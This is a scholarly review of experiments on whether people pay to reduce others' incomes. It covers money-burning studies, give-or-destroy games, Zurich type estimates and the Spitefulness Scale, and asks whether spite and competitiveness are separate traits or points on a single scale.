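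The standard tests of social value orientation measure only whether people who are ahead will harm others, so the people they classify as competitors correspond to the bottom row of the nine types. The 4% and 13% here are in the same range as the 2.7% and 13.7% that Liu and colleagues found with the Slider and Triple Dominance measures. The samples and prices differ, so the match may partly be luck.

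The national comparison is uncertain because the two versions of the test differed. The Danish version could detect a willingness to pay 8 øre to take away a krone, while the German one counted people as selfish unless they would pay about 20 cents to change the other person's income by a euro, so it should have classified fewer people as spiteful. But the German version asked people to mark a single switching point on each list, so they could not contradict themselves within a list, and careless participants stayed in the sample. In Denmark, the main analysis excluded the 27% of deciders who switched more than once. The expected stakes were also lower in Germany, because the researchers paid only 250 of the roughly 2,800 deciders for their choices.

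The equality-averse share gives a rough idea of how much of the measured spite could be carelessness. People who chose their switching points at random should land in the equality-averse group about as often as in the spiteful one. If all the equality-averse Germans were careless, about 3 of the 9 percentage points of spite could also be noise, leaving around 6%.

Careless participants could also always pick the equal split, which would count as inequality aversion. Hedegaard and colleagues doubt that the equal split acts as an anchor, because few students usually test as inequality-averse, and a variant of the test without an equal reference point produced about as many as Kerschbamer found. These are good reasons to think the type is real, but they don't show that it makes up 65% of Germans. Even among the 144 students in the German sample, 49% were inequality-averse, about twice the share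 in Innsbruck.

Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024) found a similar pattern with a different method in *The Missing Type*. They asked 815 people, representative of the Swiss population in age, gender and region, to choose from twelve sets of seven allocations. In some sets people could pay to raise another person's payoff, and in others they could pay to lower it. An algorithm that did not fix the number of groups in advance sorted them into three: 50.8% were inequality-averse, 34.4% altruistic and 14.8% selfish. The altruists would pay to help people who had less than they did, but not to harm people who had more.

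No spiteful or purely envious group appeared, although the choices on offer allowed for both. But the algorithm groups people who behave alike, and it could easily have merged a few percent of spiteful people into a larger group. The Swiss data therefore make a large spiteful group unlikely, but they don't rule out one as small as the 3 to 9% found in Denmark and Germany.

The most that participants had to give up to reduce the other person's payoff by one unit was 0.67 units in Innsbruck and 0.32 in Denmark. At any price below 1, the other person loses more than the participant does, so harming them also improves the participant's relative position. These experiments therefore can't separate a taste for harm from a wish to be ahead that applies whether the participant is currently ahead or behind.

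### Three types among Zurich students

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk estimated the two weights from many more choices per person. They invited 200 students in Zurich to make 117 choices in February 2010, and 174 returned three months later to make the same choices again. The researchers excluded 14 who answered very inconsistently, leaving 160. In 39 of the choices, the decider divided money with a passive person. In the other 78, that person had first made a kind or unkind move.

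Deciders faced the same trades from different positions. In one choice the decider was behind, and the options were 450 points for the decider and 1020 for the other person, or 210 and 720. In another the decider was ahead, and the options were 990 and 480, or 750 and 180. Both times, the second option gave the decider 240 fewer points and the other person 300 fewer. At 100 points per franc, taking it cost the decider 2.40 francs if a lottery selected that choice for payment.

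To find types, the researchers fitted a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a set number of types, each with its own weights and its own tendency to make mistakes. Without specifying the types' characteristics in advance, they estimated the weights and shares that made the observed choices most likely, then calculated each person's probability of belonging to each type. Three types gave the clearest assignments. With two, the model did not separate the hostile minority from the others, and with four, the results varied too much between sessions.

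In the table, the model's estimates are converted to the weight b, with the first session before the second.

| Type | Share | b when behind | b when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40.5%, 35.6% | 0.19, 0.24 | 0.86, 0.98 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47.4%, 54.4% | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.15, 0.10 |
| Behind-averse | 12.1%, 10.0% | −0.30, −0.25 | −0.13, −0.05 |

Bruhin and colleagues report that the behind-averse type would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone richer, but their utility function implies about 30 cents. The estimated weight on the richer person's payoff, σ, is −0.437, which gives the person's own payoff a weight of 1.437, and 0.437/1.437 is 0.30. The 78 cents comes from dividing by 1 − 0.437 instead. The corrected figure indicates a fairly mild degree of spite, close to the cut-point for a competitor on the Triple Dominance Measure.

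Bruhin and colleagues describe this type as selfish when ahead because its weight there was not significantly different from zero. The first session was weak evidence for this, since the 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.30 to 0.16 and these people could have been almost as hostile when ahead as when behind. The second session gave a narrower interval, from −0.13 to 0.06, which supports envy much better than unconditional spite.

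No purely selfish type emerged, even though simulations showed that the method would have found one. The moderate altruists are close to selfish, and a less sensitive test would probably have labelled many of them as selfish. There was no inequality-averse type either, probably more because of who took part than because of the options they were given. The Zurich choices never included an equal split, which people may find attractive in itself, but when Epper and colleagues offered equal splits to 65 Zurich students, only one mostly chose to equalize payoffs.

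### Whether the behind-averse type is stable

The estimated weights and shares of the three types changed little over three months, but individuals were less stable. Although 76% of people stayed in the same type, only 9 of the 19 behind-averse people did. Of the other ten, eight became moderate altruists and two became strong altruists. The behind-averse group also made the noisiest choices in both sessions, so some of its members may have been inconsistent rather than hostile.

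The researchers also used the weights from the second session to predict behaviour in other games. In a trust game, the trusted player could keep 1,200 points and leave the other player with nothing, or give up some points so that the other player got 900. The weights predicted that behind-averse people would never give up any points, since they put no positive weight on anyone else's payoff. But when the sacrifice was small or moderate, they gave up points about as often as moderate altruists did. Being trusted seems to have raised the weight they put on the other player's payoff, which Levine's model allows.

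In two further games, players could pay 10 points to raise or lower another player's payoff by 100, up to three times. Behind-averse people punished the most, but their punishment was significant only after the other player had acted unkindly. Bruhin and colleagues treat this as a sign that reactions to unkindness vary between games. But envy would produce the same pattern, because the unkind moves left the punisher behind, with 300 against 900 or 500 against 700, while the kind ones left them level or ahead. Envy cannot explain why both altruistic types also punished unkind moves, since they put positive weight on the other player's payoff even when behind.

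### One motive or two

Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, argue that simple models of altruism or spite cannot explain why the same people raise others' payoffs in some situations and lower them in others. They make the same objection to social value orientation, because it treats each person as either altruistic or envious. The objection works against a fixed weight on others' payoffs, but it doesn't show that helping and harming come from separate motives, because an inequality-averse person does both to reduce the gap in payoffs.

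The correlation between the two scores better shows how many dimensions are needed. If each person had a single weight, whether ahead or behind, people who were kinder when ahead would also be kinder when behind, and the correlation would be close to 1. Hedegaard and colleagues found no correlation in Denmark, and Kerschbamer and Müller found one of −0.39 in Germany.

If both scores are on a common scale and their correlation is r, a share of (1 + r)/2 of the variation lies along the line from spite to altruism, and the remaining (1 − r)/2 lies along the line from equality aversion to inequality aversion. The first share is about half in Denmark and 30% in Germany. Random errors would bring the correlation closer to zero, so the Danish figure may understate how closely the two scores rise and fall together. Such errors cannot explain the negative correlation in Germany, although a habit of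 always picking the equal split could.

Each dimension is also associated with different personal characteristics. In the German data, older people were kinder when ahead and more hostile when behind, so age goes with a stronger wish for equality. More educated people were kinder in both positions, so education goes with less spite and more altruism. These effects are small, and the characteristics together explained only 2 to 5% of the differences between people. Still, a single weight could not explain why age is related to the two scores in opposite directions.

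The second dimension is therefore real, but it concerns equality rather than spite. Helping and harming remain opposites both when a person is ahead and when they are behind. Most people who pay to harm someone richer are neutral or generous towards someone poorer, so they are better described as concerned about their standing than as wishing to harm people in general.

Equality-averse people are harder to fit into this account. Starting from the same equal split with the same stranger, they would pay to raise the stranger's payoff and also pay to lower it. This is close to what the independence claim predicts for someone high on both tendencies. There were only about 7 of them in Denmark, but so few people there were willing to harm that only about 9 would be expected by chance if helping and harming from an equal split were unrelated. In Germany there were about 81, against roughly 31 expected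 by chance. Some of these people may have both tendencies, or they may have answered carelessly. Giving them the same choices again would help to show which.

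## Experiments in which people pay to lower another's income

In a money-burning experiment, people start with some money and can pay to destroy part of someone else's. The experimenter sets the price, and each price a person accepts shows how far below zero their weight b on the other person's income must be, if they have a fixed weight at all.

### Burning at prices from 2 to 25 pence

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, brought 116 people, most of them students, to a laboratory at Warwick in groups of four. Screens kept the players from seeing one another, and nobody learned who had done what. The players first won money by betting. Two of the four, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, had more to bet with and then received a gift. They ended up with about £11 on average, and the other two with about £6. In the last stage, all four could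 simultaneously pay to destroy one another's money, at a price of 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

Although nobody could gain money by burning other players' money, 62.5% of the players did it, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. The share of players who burned did not depend on the price, but they burned less at the highest price, an average of £3.15 each compared with about £5.60 at the three lower prices.

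If people's weights were fixed, the share who burned money could stay the same at every price only if most people had a weight below −0.25 and hardly anyone's fell between −0.25 and −0.02. Levine's estimates, by contrast, imply that 72% would burn a typical stranger's money at the three lower prices and 20% at the highest. A majority below −0.25 is also hard to believe because only 13.7% of Liu and colleagues' classified participants counted as competitors on the Triple Dominance Measure, where harm costs about 0.30. The game probably made people more hostile than they usually are to strangers.

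Unfair gifts were probably one reason players burned each other's money. Players burned the most from the richest of the others, although their own wealth did not predict how much they burned. In a regression, each extra pound that someone had received as a gift raised the amount poorer players burned by about a pound, well above the effect of a pound won by betting. A model that only puts a weight on another person's payoff cannot explain this difference, because the weight would be the same wherever the money came from.

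Another cause is the expectation of being attacked. One player, who had received a gift and won the most, wrote afterwards that they burned the others' money first because they expected the others to burn theirs. Burning could not protect anyone's money, so this was revenge taken in advance. Some players may also have expected to lose everything. Burning would then have cost them nothing, because no balance could fall below zero. Zizzo and Oswald checked this and found that burners and non-burners ended up with nothing about equally often (26% and 28%). In a later experiment by Zizzo, only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect, so players had no reason to think about what the others would do. The results were broadly similar.

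Misunderstanding of the game explains little of the burning. When the experimenters added a spoken explanation and checked that each player understood, the share who burned other players' money fell from 67% to 58% among those whose questionnaires showed that they had understood it.

### Free destruction and hidden destruction

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) removed any unfair advantage by letting all participants expect the same earnings. They paid 40 students in Tilburg to rate magazine advertisements. After each round, the two members of an anonymous pair could each destroy up to 80 cents of the other's pay, at no cost to themselves. The pairs stayed together for eight or ten rounds.

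The students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when they could see exactly what their partner had destroyed, and in 39.4% when a random loss of up to €1.60 hid most of the damage. The rate did not vary noticeably with the size of the loss a student had just suffered, or with the number of advertisements they had rated, which showed whether they were probably richer or poorer than their partner.

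Because destroying money cost nothing, these choices show only that b was zero or below. Some students may have done it out of boredom, and Abbink and Sadrieh also acknowledge that some may have done it because they expected their partner to.

In a later experiment, reported in *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), two people with equal amounts of money each decided once whether to pay to reduce the other's. Significantly more people chose to destroy the other's money when chance might destroy it anyway. A model with a fixed weight on the other person's income predicts the opposite, because harm becomes more expensive. If chance destroys the money with probability p, someone who pays c to destroy d makes a difference only with probability 1 − p, so the price per unit of expected harm rises from c/d to c/[(1 − p)d]. People seem to hold back from harm partly because they would feel responsible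 for it, and the single-weight model has no term for that.

### Harming people who had cooperated

*Spite and Development* (Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade, 2008) reports some of the highest rates of people paying to harm others, in villages in Uttar Pradesh, northern India. Three men from different villages played a game once. The first could send 50 rupees, about a day's wage for unskilled work, to the second. If he did, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the second man could keep all 200 rupees he now had or give half back. The third man had 100 rupees and could pay 2 rupees for every 10 he took away from the second.

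If the second man shared, all three men had 100 rupees and nobody had behaved badly. Even so, of the 205 men in the third role, between 61% and 73%, depending on the castes of the players, chose to destroy some of the second man's money. Asked why, many said that they wanted him to lose, were jealous of him or enjoyed causing a loss.

If the weight b is fixed, it must be below −0.2 for these men. But in one of the simpler games from the same research programme, where a man divided money with someone of his own caste and village, 32% of 60 men gave up 10 rupees to cut the other's payoff from 160 to 100, when they could have had 160 each. They paid about 0.17 rupees for each rupee they took away, slightly less than in the three-man game, yet only half as many men chose to harm. In the three-man game, the third man could only punish or do nothing, and he had to say in advance what he would do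 in each case. Both features may have encouraged him to punish.

In the simpler games, 32% of men cut another man's payoff from 90 to 70 when doing so was free, the same share as at a price of 0.17. When the other man was ahead, with 180 rupees against 110, 37% paid 10 to bring both down to 100. More high-caste than low-caste men did this (44% against 29%), though the difference could be due to chance.

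### How much the setting matters

People harm others much less when they can also help them. In the online experiment by Watson and colleagues, participants could use a slider to raise or lower their partner's score. Of the 346 participants, 8.4% lowered it, 66.5% raised it and the rest left it alone. The 8.4% figure may be too high, because only 9 of the 16 people who lowered the score and later answered a question about what they had done reported it correctly. The others may have been confused or ashamed. Everyone faced the same price, so the experiment cannot show whether the price mattered. People who had earned more beforehand were somewhat less generous.

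The wording of the choice can also change whom people harm. In *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011) had 103 people in Rennes decide whether to pay 10 points to destroy 50 of another person's. The other person started out richer, equal or poorer. People chose to destroy in 25% of cases, most often when the two were equal or when they themselves were far ahead. Another 56 people saw the same pairs of outcomes described as a chance to gain 10 points and give the other person 50. They refused in 24% of cases, but mainly when they were behind. Refusing therefore looks like envy, whereas destroying looks like a wish to increase one's lead.

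A fixed weight also cannot explain why the same person destroyed in some decisions but not in others. The price was 0.2 in every decision, so a person with a fixed weight should destroy every time or never. Among the people who made all fourteen decisions in the original wording, 61% destroyed at least once, but nobody did so every time.

| Experiment | Price of destroying one unit | Destruction rate | Fixed weight it would require |
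|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald | 0.02 to 0.25 | 62.5% of people | below −0.02 to below −0.25 |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, visible | 0 | 8.5% of decisions | 0 or below |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, hidden | 0 | 39.4% of decisions | 0 or below |
| Fehr and colleagues, three men | 0.20 | 61 to 73% of people | below −0.20 |
| Fehr and colleagues, two equal men | 0.17 | 32% of people | below −0.17 |
| Abbink and colleagues | 0.20 | 25% of decisions | below −0.20 |
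| Watson and colleagues | 0.33 | 8.4% of people | below −0.33 |

At prices close to 0.2, the rates of paying to lower another's income range from 25% to 73%. The populations differ, but that cannot explain the gap between the two games in Uttar Pradesh, so willingness to harm seems to depend heavily on what the situation encourages people to do.

In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) found similar variation across 95 studies with about 24,000 participants. On average, people destroyed money about 30% of the time when they could. In the 51 studies closest to the designs above, they destroyed less often when it cost them something and when everyone had obtained their income fairly. Being richer or poorer than the victim had no clear effect after controlling for other differences between studies. The analysis recorded only whether harm had a cost,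 so it cannot show how destruction changes as the price rises. Published studies did not report more destruction than unpublished ones, so selective publication probably does not explain the high rates.

### The give-or-destroy game

Most of these experiments cannot show whether the people who harm strangers are the same people who help them. Results from the simpler games in Uttar Pradesh suggest that some are. Among high-caste men who had 160 rupees and faced a man with 100, 83% gave up 10 to raise him to 150, which requires a weight of at least 0.2 on the other man's income when ahead. In a separate group, 42% chose to lower the other man's income from 90 to 70 at no cost to themselves, which requires a weight of zero or less when ahead. The shares add up to 125%, so if the groups were alike, at least a quarter of the men would have done both. But each man made only one choice, and the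 groups had 30 and 38 men.

In *The Desire to Influence Others*, an earlier version of their 2016 paper, Sadrieh and Schröder (2012) let the same people pay to raise or to lower another person's income. They recruited 170 students leaving a university cafeteria and made half of them dictators, who alone decided on the payoffs. Each dictator had 20 tokens, worth €4, and made ten decisions about one anonymous receiver. The dictator could give up 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 tokens to raise the receiver's expected payoff by the same amount in five of the decisions, and to lower it by the same amount in the other five. A random draw then picked one of the ten decisions to count.

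The receivers started with 8, 20 or 32 tokens, so some were poorer than the dictator, some equally rich and some richer. To hide the dictator's choice, the experimenters had the receiver draw the final payoff from a bag of five balls, whose values ranged from two tokens below the expected payoff to two above it. The dictator and receiver were never in the hall at the same time.

Sadrieh and Schröder analysed the 50 of 85 dictators who switched their answers at most once as the amount rose. Of these, 17 (34%) both gave and destroyed, 12 (24%) only gave, 3 (6%) only destroyed and 18 (36%) did neither. If giving and destroying had been unrelated, about 12 people would have done both. Among the 17 who did, those who gave more also tended to destroy more, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

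The receiver's wealth made little difference. A third of the dictators facing a poorer receiver did both, compared with 26% of those facing an equally wealthy one and 44% of those facing a richer one. The groups were so small that these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Why no fixed weight fits

Suppose b is the weight a dictator puts on the receiver's payoff. Giving up x tokens to raise that payoff by x changes the dictator's utility by −x + bx, so they do this only if b is at least 1. Giving up x tokens to lower it by x changes their utility by −x − bx, so they do this only if b is at most −1. No value of b meets both conditions. The table shows the values for a dictator who has 20 tokens, faces a receiver with 8 and can change the receiver's payoff by 3.

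| Weight b | Keep (20/8) | Give (17/11) | Destroy (17/5) | Best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 39 | 27 | gives, never destroys |
| 0 | 20 | 17 | 17 | neither |
| −2 | 4 | −5 | 7 | destroys, never gives |

Whatever weight a dictator puts on the receiver's tokens, the average value of giving and destroying is 3 less than the value of keeping, so at least one of them must be worse than keeping. This holds even if the weight depends on the starting position, because each dictator faced only one. It also holds if each extra token for the receiver counts for less than the last, because that lowers the average further.

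A wish to be equal or to be ahead also cannot explain why some of Sadrieh and Schröder's dictators destroyed another person's money, because each unit destroyed cost the dictator a unit and left the gap between their payoffs unchanged. Fehr and colleagues describe an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which about 13% of people contributed nothing to a common pool and then punished those who had contributed. This behaviour disappeared when a dollar spent on punishment destroyed only a dollar, so these people, unlike the dictators, apparently wanted to be ahead.

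Griesinger and Livingston's circle of motives can account for dictators who paid both to raise and to lower another's income only if they wanted to lose their own money. But people with that motive would accept all ten offers, and these dictators accepted smaller changes on average than those who only gave.

Sadrieh and Schröder propose that some people act from a desire to influence others and enjoy changing what happens to someone else, for better or worse. In their model, such a person's utility is their own payoff plus a benefit that grows with the size of the change, regardless of its direction.

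Suppose that, in addition to the weight b, the dictator values each unit of change at i for its own sake. Raising the receiver's payoff by one unit is then worth i + b, and lowering it by one unit is worth i − b. Someone with i = 1.2 and b = 0 will both give and destroy one for one. Someone with i = 0.4 and b = 0.8 will only give, and someone with i = 0.4 and b = −0.8 will only destroy. Describing a person now takes both i and b, but altruism and spite are still opposite values of b.

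The independence claim predicts the same choices if people have separate tastes for helping, worth i + b, and for harming, worth i − b. The correlation of 0.94, though it comes from only 17 people, is better explained by a desire for influence, since there is no particular reason to expect two separate tastes to be equally strong in the same person.

### Other explanations for giving and destroying

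Sadrieh and Schröder ran two more experiments, both with poorer receivers. In one, 30 dictators knew that their receiver would learn about all ten decisions. In the other, 50 dictators first had to say which choices they thought the experimenter wanted, and some earned money if their answers matched experts' opinions. The table counts the dictators who answered in an orderly way.

| Experiment | Orderly answers | Gave and destroyed | Only gave | Only destroyed | Neither |
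|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden choices | 50 of 85 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Receiver fully informed | 17 of 30 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Beliefs asked first, unpaid | 11 of 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Beliefs asked first, paid | 18 of 30 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 96 of 165 | 32 | 29 | 3 | 32 |

The full-information experiment shows that the pattern does not depend on secrecy. Dictators gave more when the receiver would find out, but about 40% still destroyed something.

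Random guessing would explain few of the 32 dictators who appeared to have both given and destroyed, even though 42% of all dictators gave disorderly answers. Someone who guessed every answer would produce an orderly pattern in both sets of five only about 10% of the time. Even if all 69 disorderly dictators were guessing, only about 7 other guessers would have given orderly answers, and about 6 of those would appear to have both given and destroyed, leaving 26 of the 32 unexplained. Guessing would also not make the amounts given and destroyed rise together.

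Systematic misreading is harder to rule out. On the decision form, the dictator's cost fell from 5 tokens to 1 over the five destroying decisions, then rose from 1 to 5 over the five giving ones. A dictator who simply ticked "modify" whenever this cost was small would appear to give and destroy in equal amounts. In the full-information experiment, the form also showed the receiver's payoff in numbers, which should have made this mistake less likely, but 7 of 17 dictators still both gave and destroyed. No quiz checked that the dictators understood the choices.

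The experiment on beliefs is weaker evidence against experimenter demand than Sadrieh and Schröder suggest. They tested each amount separately and found no significant link between destroying and believing that the experimenter wanted destruction. But across all five amounts, dictators destroyed in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought the experimenter wanted it (35%) and in 11 of the 108 where they thought the opposite (10%). These cases come from only 29 people, and some may have assumed that the experimenter wanted what they themselves wanted. Demand could have encouraged some of the destruction, but it cannot explain all of it, because almost half of the destructive choices went against what the dictator thought the experimenter wanted.

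The experiments also do not rule out that dictators simply wanted to do something rather than nothing. Karakostas and colleagues raise this problem for games that offer only one choice, and note that Sadrieh and Schröder tried to control for it. A dictator who merely wanted to act could have given instead of destroying, but someone who prefers ticking "modify" to ticking "do not modify" would both give and destroy, which is the pattern in question. Destroying one token also cost only 2 cents on average, because a token was worth 20 cents and only one decision in ten counted.

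In the Rennes experiment, people chose the harmful outcome about equally often whether it required action or inaction, which suggests that a wish to act is not a general cause of destruction. Researchers could test this directly in the give-or-destroy game by adding offers to give up tokens with no effect on the receiver. People who want to affect the receiver would refuse these offers, while people who just want to do something would accept some of them.

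### Whether the pattern appears elsewhere

All four sets of results in the table come from the team that designed the game, and in the final version Sadrieh and Schröder again report that a third of people both give and destroy. Other researchers have found less destruction with similar designs. Abbink and colleagues mention an experiment by Iriberri and Rey-Biel in which dictators could pay either to give or to destroy. About 10% destroyed, compared with 40% in Sadrieh and Schröder's first experiment.

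Large surveys using the Equality Equivalence Test found few people who would pay both to raise and to lower a stranger's payoff. Anyone willing to do both at a one-for-one price should also do so at the lower prices in these surveys, and would be classified as equality-averse. Only 1.1% of the Danish sample and 2.9% of the German sample were classified this way. The Swiss study by Epper and colleagues, which also let people pay to help and to harm, found no such group.

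The discrepancy could come from the students in the cafeteria, from confusion, or from how the experiments present the choice. The surveys show two divisions of money side by side, with neither marked as the starting point. On Sadrieh and Schröder's form, participants choose whether to modify what another person will get. If people enjoy changing someone's payoff, this motive may affect their decisions only when they see the choice as a change.

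## Whether competitive people differ in kind from selfish ones

Tests of social value orientation classify people as competitors if the weight b they place on the other person's payoff falls below some cut-point. Competitors might differ from individualists only in having a somewhat lower b, or they might differ in other ways too. Researchers can find out by comparing the two groups on things the tests do not measure, such as trust in strangers.

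If competitors differ from individualists only in degree, any trait that is lower in individualists than in prosocials should be lower still in competitors. A continuous score should also predict people's behaviour at least as well as the three categories. Evidence of a separate type could be a trait that breaks this order, or a drop between individualists and competitors that is much too large for their difference in b.

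### Trust and consideration for strangers

Liu and colleagues had data on four such outcomes. To measure social mindfulness, the experimenters asked people to take one of several products, such as one orange cap and three blue ones, before someone else chose. Taking a blue cap leaves the other person a choice of colours. People also rated their trust in others from 1 to 7 and estimated how many people out of 100 would return a lost wallet containing $200. The table gives the averages for the Triple Dominance groups.

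| Outcome | Prosocials | Individualists | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that leave the unique product | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| General trust | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.31 |
| Wallets returned by people in general | 41.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| Wallets returned by people in one's community | 61.3 | 58.1 | 51.0 |

All four outcomes fall in the order we would expect if selfishness lay between altruism and spite on a single line. The difference in general trust between individualists and competitors is small enough to be due to chance. The order is the same with the Slider categories, where neither general trust nor trust in the community differs reliably between individualists and competitors.

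Cooperation follows the same order. Liu and colleagues combined earlier experiments on social dilemmas, in which each person gains by contributing less but everyone does better if all contribute. Competitors cooperated 0.88 standard deviations less than prosocials and 0.34 less than individualists.

The size of the drops is less clear evidence. The three groups' average Slider angles were about 31°, 15° and 7°, so if each outcome changed in proportion to the angle, the second drop, from individualists to competitors, should be half the first. It is nearly as large as the first for social mindfulness and for wallets in general, and twice as large for wallets in the community. But the Slider Measure compresses negative weights, so the real gap between individualists and competitors is probably larger than 8°. The community result may also partly reflect where people live, because competitors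 are more common in some countries than others and country accounts for 19% of the variation in that answer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that competitors may take the unique product to express a negative attitude towards others, but indifference would be enough to explain the competitors' average. Someone who ignores the other person and likes both colours equally might choose at random, and would then leave the unique product half the time.

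The continuous angle also predicted all four outcomes better than either set of categories. Liu and colleagues compared the models on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better and a difference of 10 is usually considered large. The angle scored lower than the Triple Dominance categories by 124 points for social mindfulness, 60 for general trust, 57 for wallets in general and 18 for wallets in the community. It scored lower than the Slider's own categories by 132, 34, 26 and 15 points on the same outcomes, in the same order.

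This is good evidence that differences within the categories matter. It is weaker evidence about competitors, because they make up only 2.7% of the sample on the Slider Measure. Most of the angle's advantage must therefore come from distinguishing degrees of generosity among everyone else. A more direct test would be to add a separate term for competitors to the model with the angle and check whether the fit improves.

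### Findings that seem to break the order

Liu and colleagues argue that competitors are a meaningful category of their own, and cite several experiments in which they behave unlike both other groups. In one of these findings, competitors decide more slowly than individualists. That is consistent with placing everyone on a single line according to the weight they give another person's payoff, because anyone whose weight isn't zero has to consider both payoffs.

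Competitors also respond differently to tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In an experiment by Kuhlman and Marshello, cited by Liu and colleagues, prosocials and individualists came to cooperate with a partner who played tit-for-tat, but competitors did not.

A weight near −1 predicts this. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 8 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 12 and the other player nothing. Someone who defects against tit-for-tat gets an outcome worth 12 in that round instead of 8 + 8b, a gain of 4 − 8b. If they keep defecting, each later round is worth 4 + 4b instead of 8 + 8b, a loss of 4 + 4b. If the game is equally likely to end after any round, cooperation pays only when the expected number of further rounds is at least

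(1 − 2b)/(1 + b).

| Weight b | Further rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 2.3 |
| −0.5 | 4 |
| −0.8 | 13 |
| −0.9 | 28 |
| −1 | cooperation never pays |

Here a gradual change in the weight b is enough to produce an abrupt change in behaviour, which would normally suggest a separate type. In a game expected to last another ten rounds, for example, people with a weight of −0.5 would cooperate but people with a weight of −0.8 would not. The explanation works only if the competitors in the experiment had weights well below −0.3, the cut-point on the Triple Dominance Measure, because people just below it should cooperate in all but very short games.

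Individualists will cooperate when it benefits them, whereas a competitor may still refuse and discourage the rest of a group. That is a good reason to study them separately, even if they differ only in degree.

Competitors are also worse than individualists at predicting a partner's preferences. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to expect others to be like themselves. If everyone guessed that a stranger shared their own orientation, competitors would make the most mistakes simply because they are rare. Based on the shares from the Triple Dominance Measure, prosocials would be right 54% of the time, individualists 32% and competitors 14%.

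A result from Roth and colleagues on shared rewards is harder to explain. Competitors were more likely than others to prefer a small immediate reward to a larger delayed one, while prosocials and individualists did not differ. If each person receives x, the reward is worth (1 + b)x to someone who gives the other person's share weight b. The same factor multiplies the immediate and delayed rewards, so b should not affect which is better, except that at b = −1 both are worth nothing.

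A single weight could still explain the result if people find waiting itself unpleasant. Competitors would then be less willing to wait because they value the extra reward less. But prosocials value it more than individualists do, so they should have been the most patient. The result is the best evidence for a difference in kind among the findings that Liu and colleagues cite, although one study could easily miss a modest difference between prosocials and individualists.

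### How errors and small groups can hide a type

Measurement error can make separate types look like a continuum. Suppose that half of the people whom the Triple Dominance Measure labels competitors are really individualists. The real competitors would then differ from individualists by twice as much as the averages show, and would leave the unique product 43% of the time rather than 51%. This is a serious possibility, since most of the people labeled competitors did not count as competitors on the Slider Measure.

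Unreliable scores also weaken correlations. The Slider items with a competitive option had a reliability of 0.47, and the observed correlation falls in proportion to the square root of reliability. A true correlation of 0.30 between competitiveness and another trait would therefore appear as about 0.21, even if the experimenters measured the other trait perfectly.

The Slider Measure also has a limited range. It cannot distinguish between weights below −0.43, so it cannot show whether trust keeps falling as b goes from −0.5 to −2, or whether people who would pay a dollar to destroy a dollar of someone else's money differ from those who merely want to be ahead.

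In *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) object to sorting people into categories because it restricts the variation in the data and reduces the chance of finding real effects. In one of their experiments, 148 people chose among 85/15, 100/50, 85/85 and 50/100, and only six took the competitive 85/15, far too few to establish what competitors are like.

Liu and colleagues found a difference of 0.34 standard deviations between individualists and competitors in social dilemmas. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a study would need about 850 people with the Triple Dominance Measure and about 2,700 with the Slider Measure, assuming the same shares of each type as in their sample. Many researchers have merged the two groups as "proselfs", which makes it impossible to see whether they differ.

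Neither of two findings that people fall into groups shows that competitive people are a distinct type. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 Swiss study led by Ernst Fehr, in which people fell into distinct groups. None of those groups was competitive, so the study may support types in general but not a competitive type. In a bidding experiment by Kimbrough and Reiss, about a quarter of people consistently harmed their opponents by raising the price those opponents paid, and most of the others consistently did not. But doing this harm was free and carried no risk, so anyone who put a negative weight on the opponent's payoff should always have done it, and anyone who put a positive weight on it never should have. Even a smooth spread of weights would therefore produce two groups.

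### The Spitefulness Scale

Personality questionnaires cover many more situations than choices about money do. In *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014) wrote 31 statements about harming others at some loss to oneself and asked 946 students and 297 other American adults how far they agreed. They kept the 17 that best distinguished people high in spitefulness from people low in it. The losses range from a fine to a few wasted minutes, and one item is about taking a punch so that someone the respondent dislikes gets two. If punches hurt everyone equally, agreeing implies that the respondent puts a weight below −0.5 on that person's welfare.

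Marcus and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain why people's answers to many questions are correlated. One factor was enough for their purposes, so they treated spitefulness as a single trait. But the people respondents would harm in the 17 items are rarely neutral strangers.

| Whom the respondent would harm | Items |
|---|---|
| People the respondent dislikes | 6 |
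| People who are complaining, impatient or waiting | 5 |
| People who deserve punishment | 2 |
| Politicians the respondent opposed | 2 |
| Classmates who would get more extra credit | 2 |

Someone could score high on most of these items by being quick to retaliate or by intensely disliking particular people. The extra-credit items come closer to describing unprovoked harm, but envy alone could explain why someone agrees with them, because the respondent would otherwise end up behind.

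The scale also seems to measure something different from competitiveness. Five of the original 31 statements were about other people getting more than oneself, such as larger raises. Marcus and colleagues dropped three of them because they did a poor job of distinguishing spiteful people from others. The five correlated 0.46 on average with the common factor, compared with 0.72 for the six statements about disliked people. Part of the gap may come from wording, since two of the five describe being happy for others and are scored in reverse. Still, wishing harm on people one dislikes appears more central to what the scale measures than wishing to be ahead.

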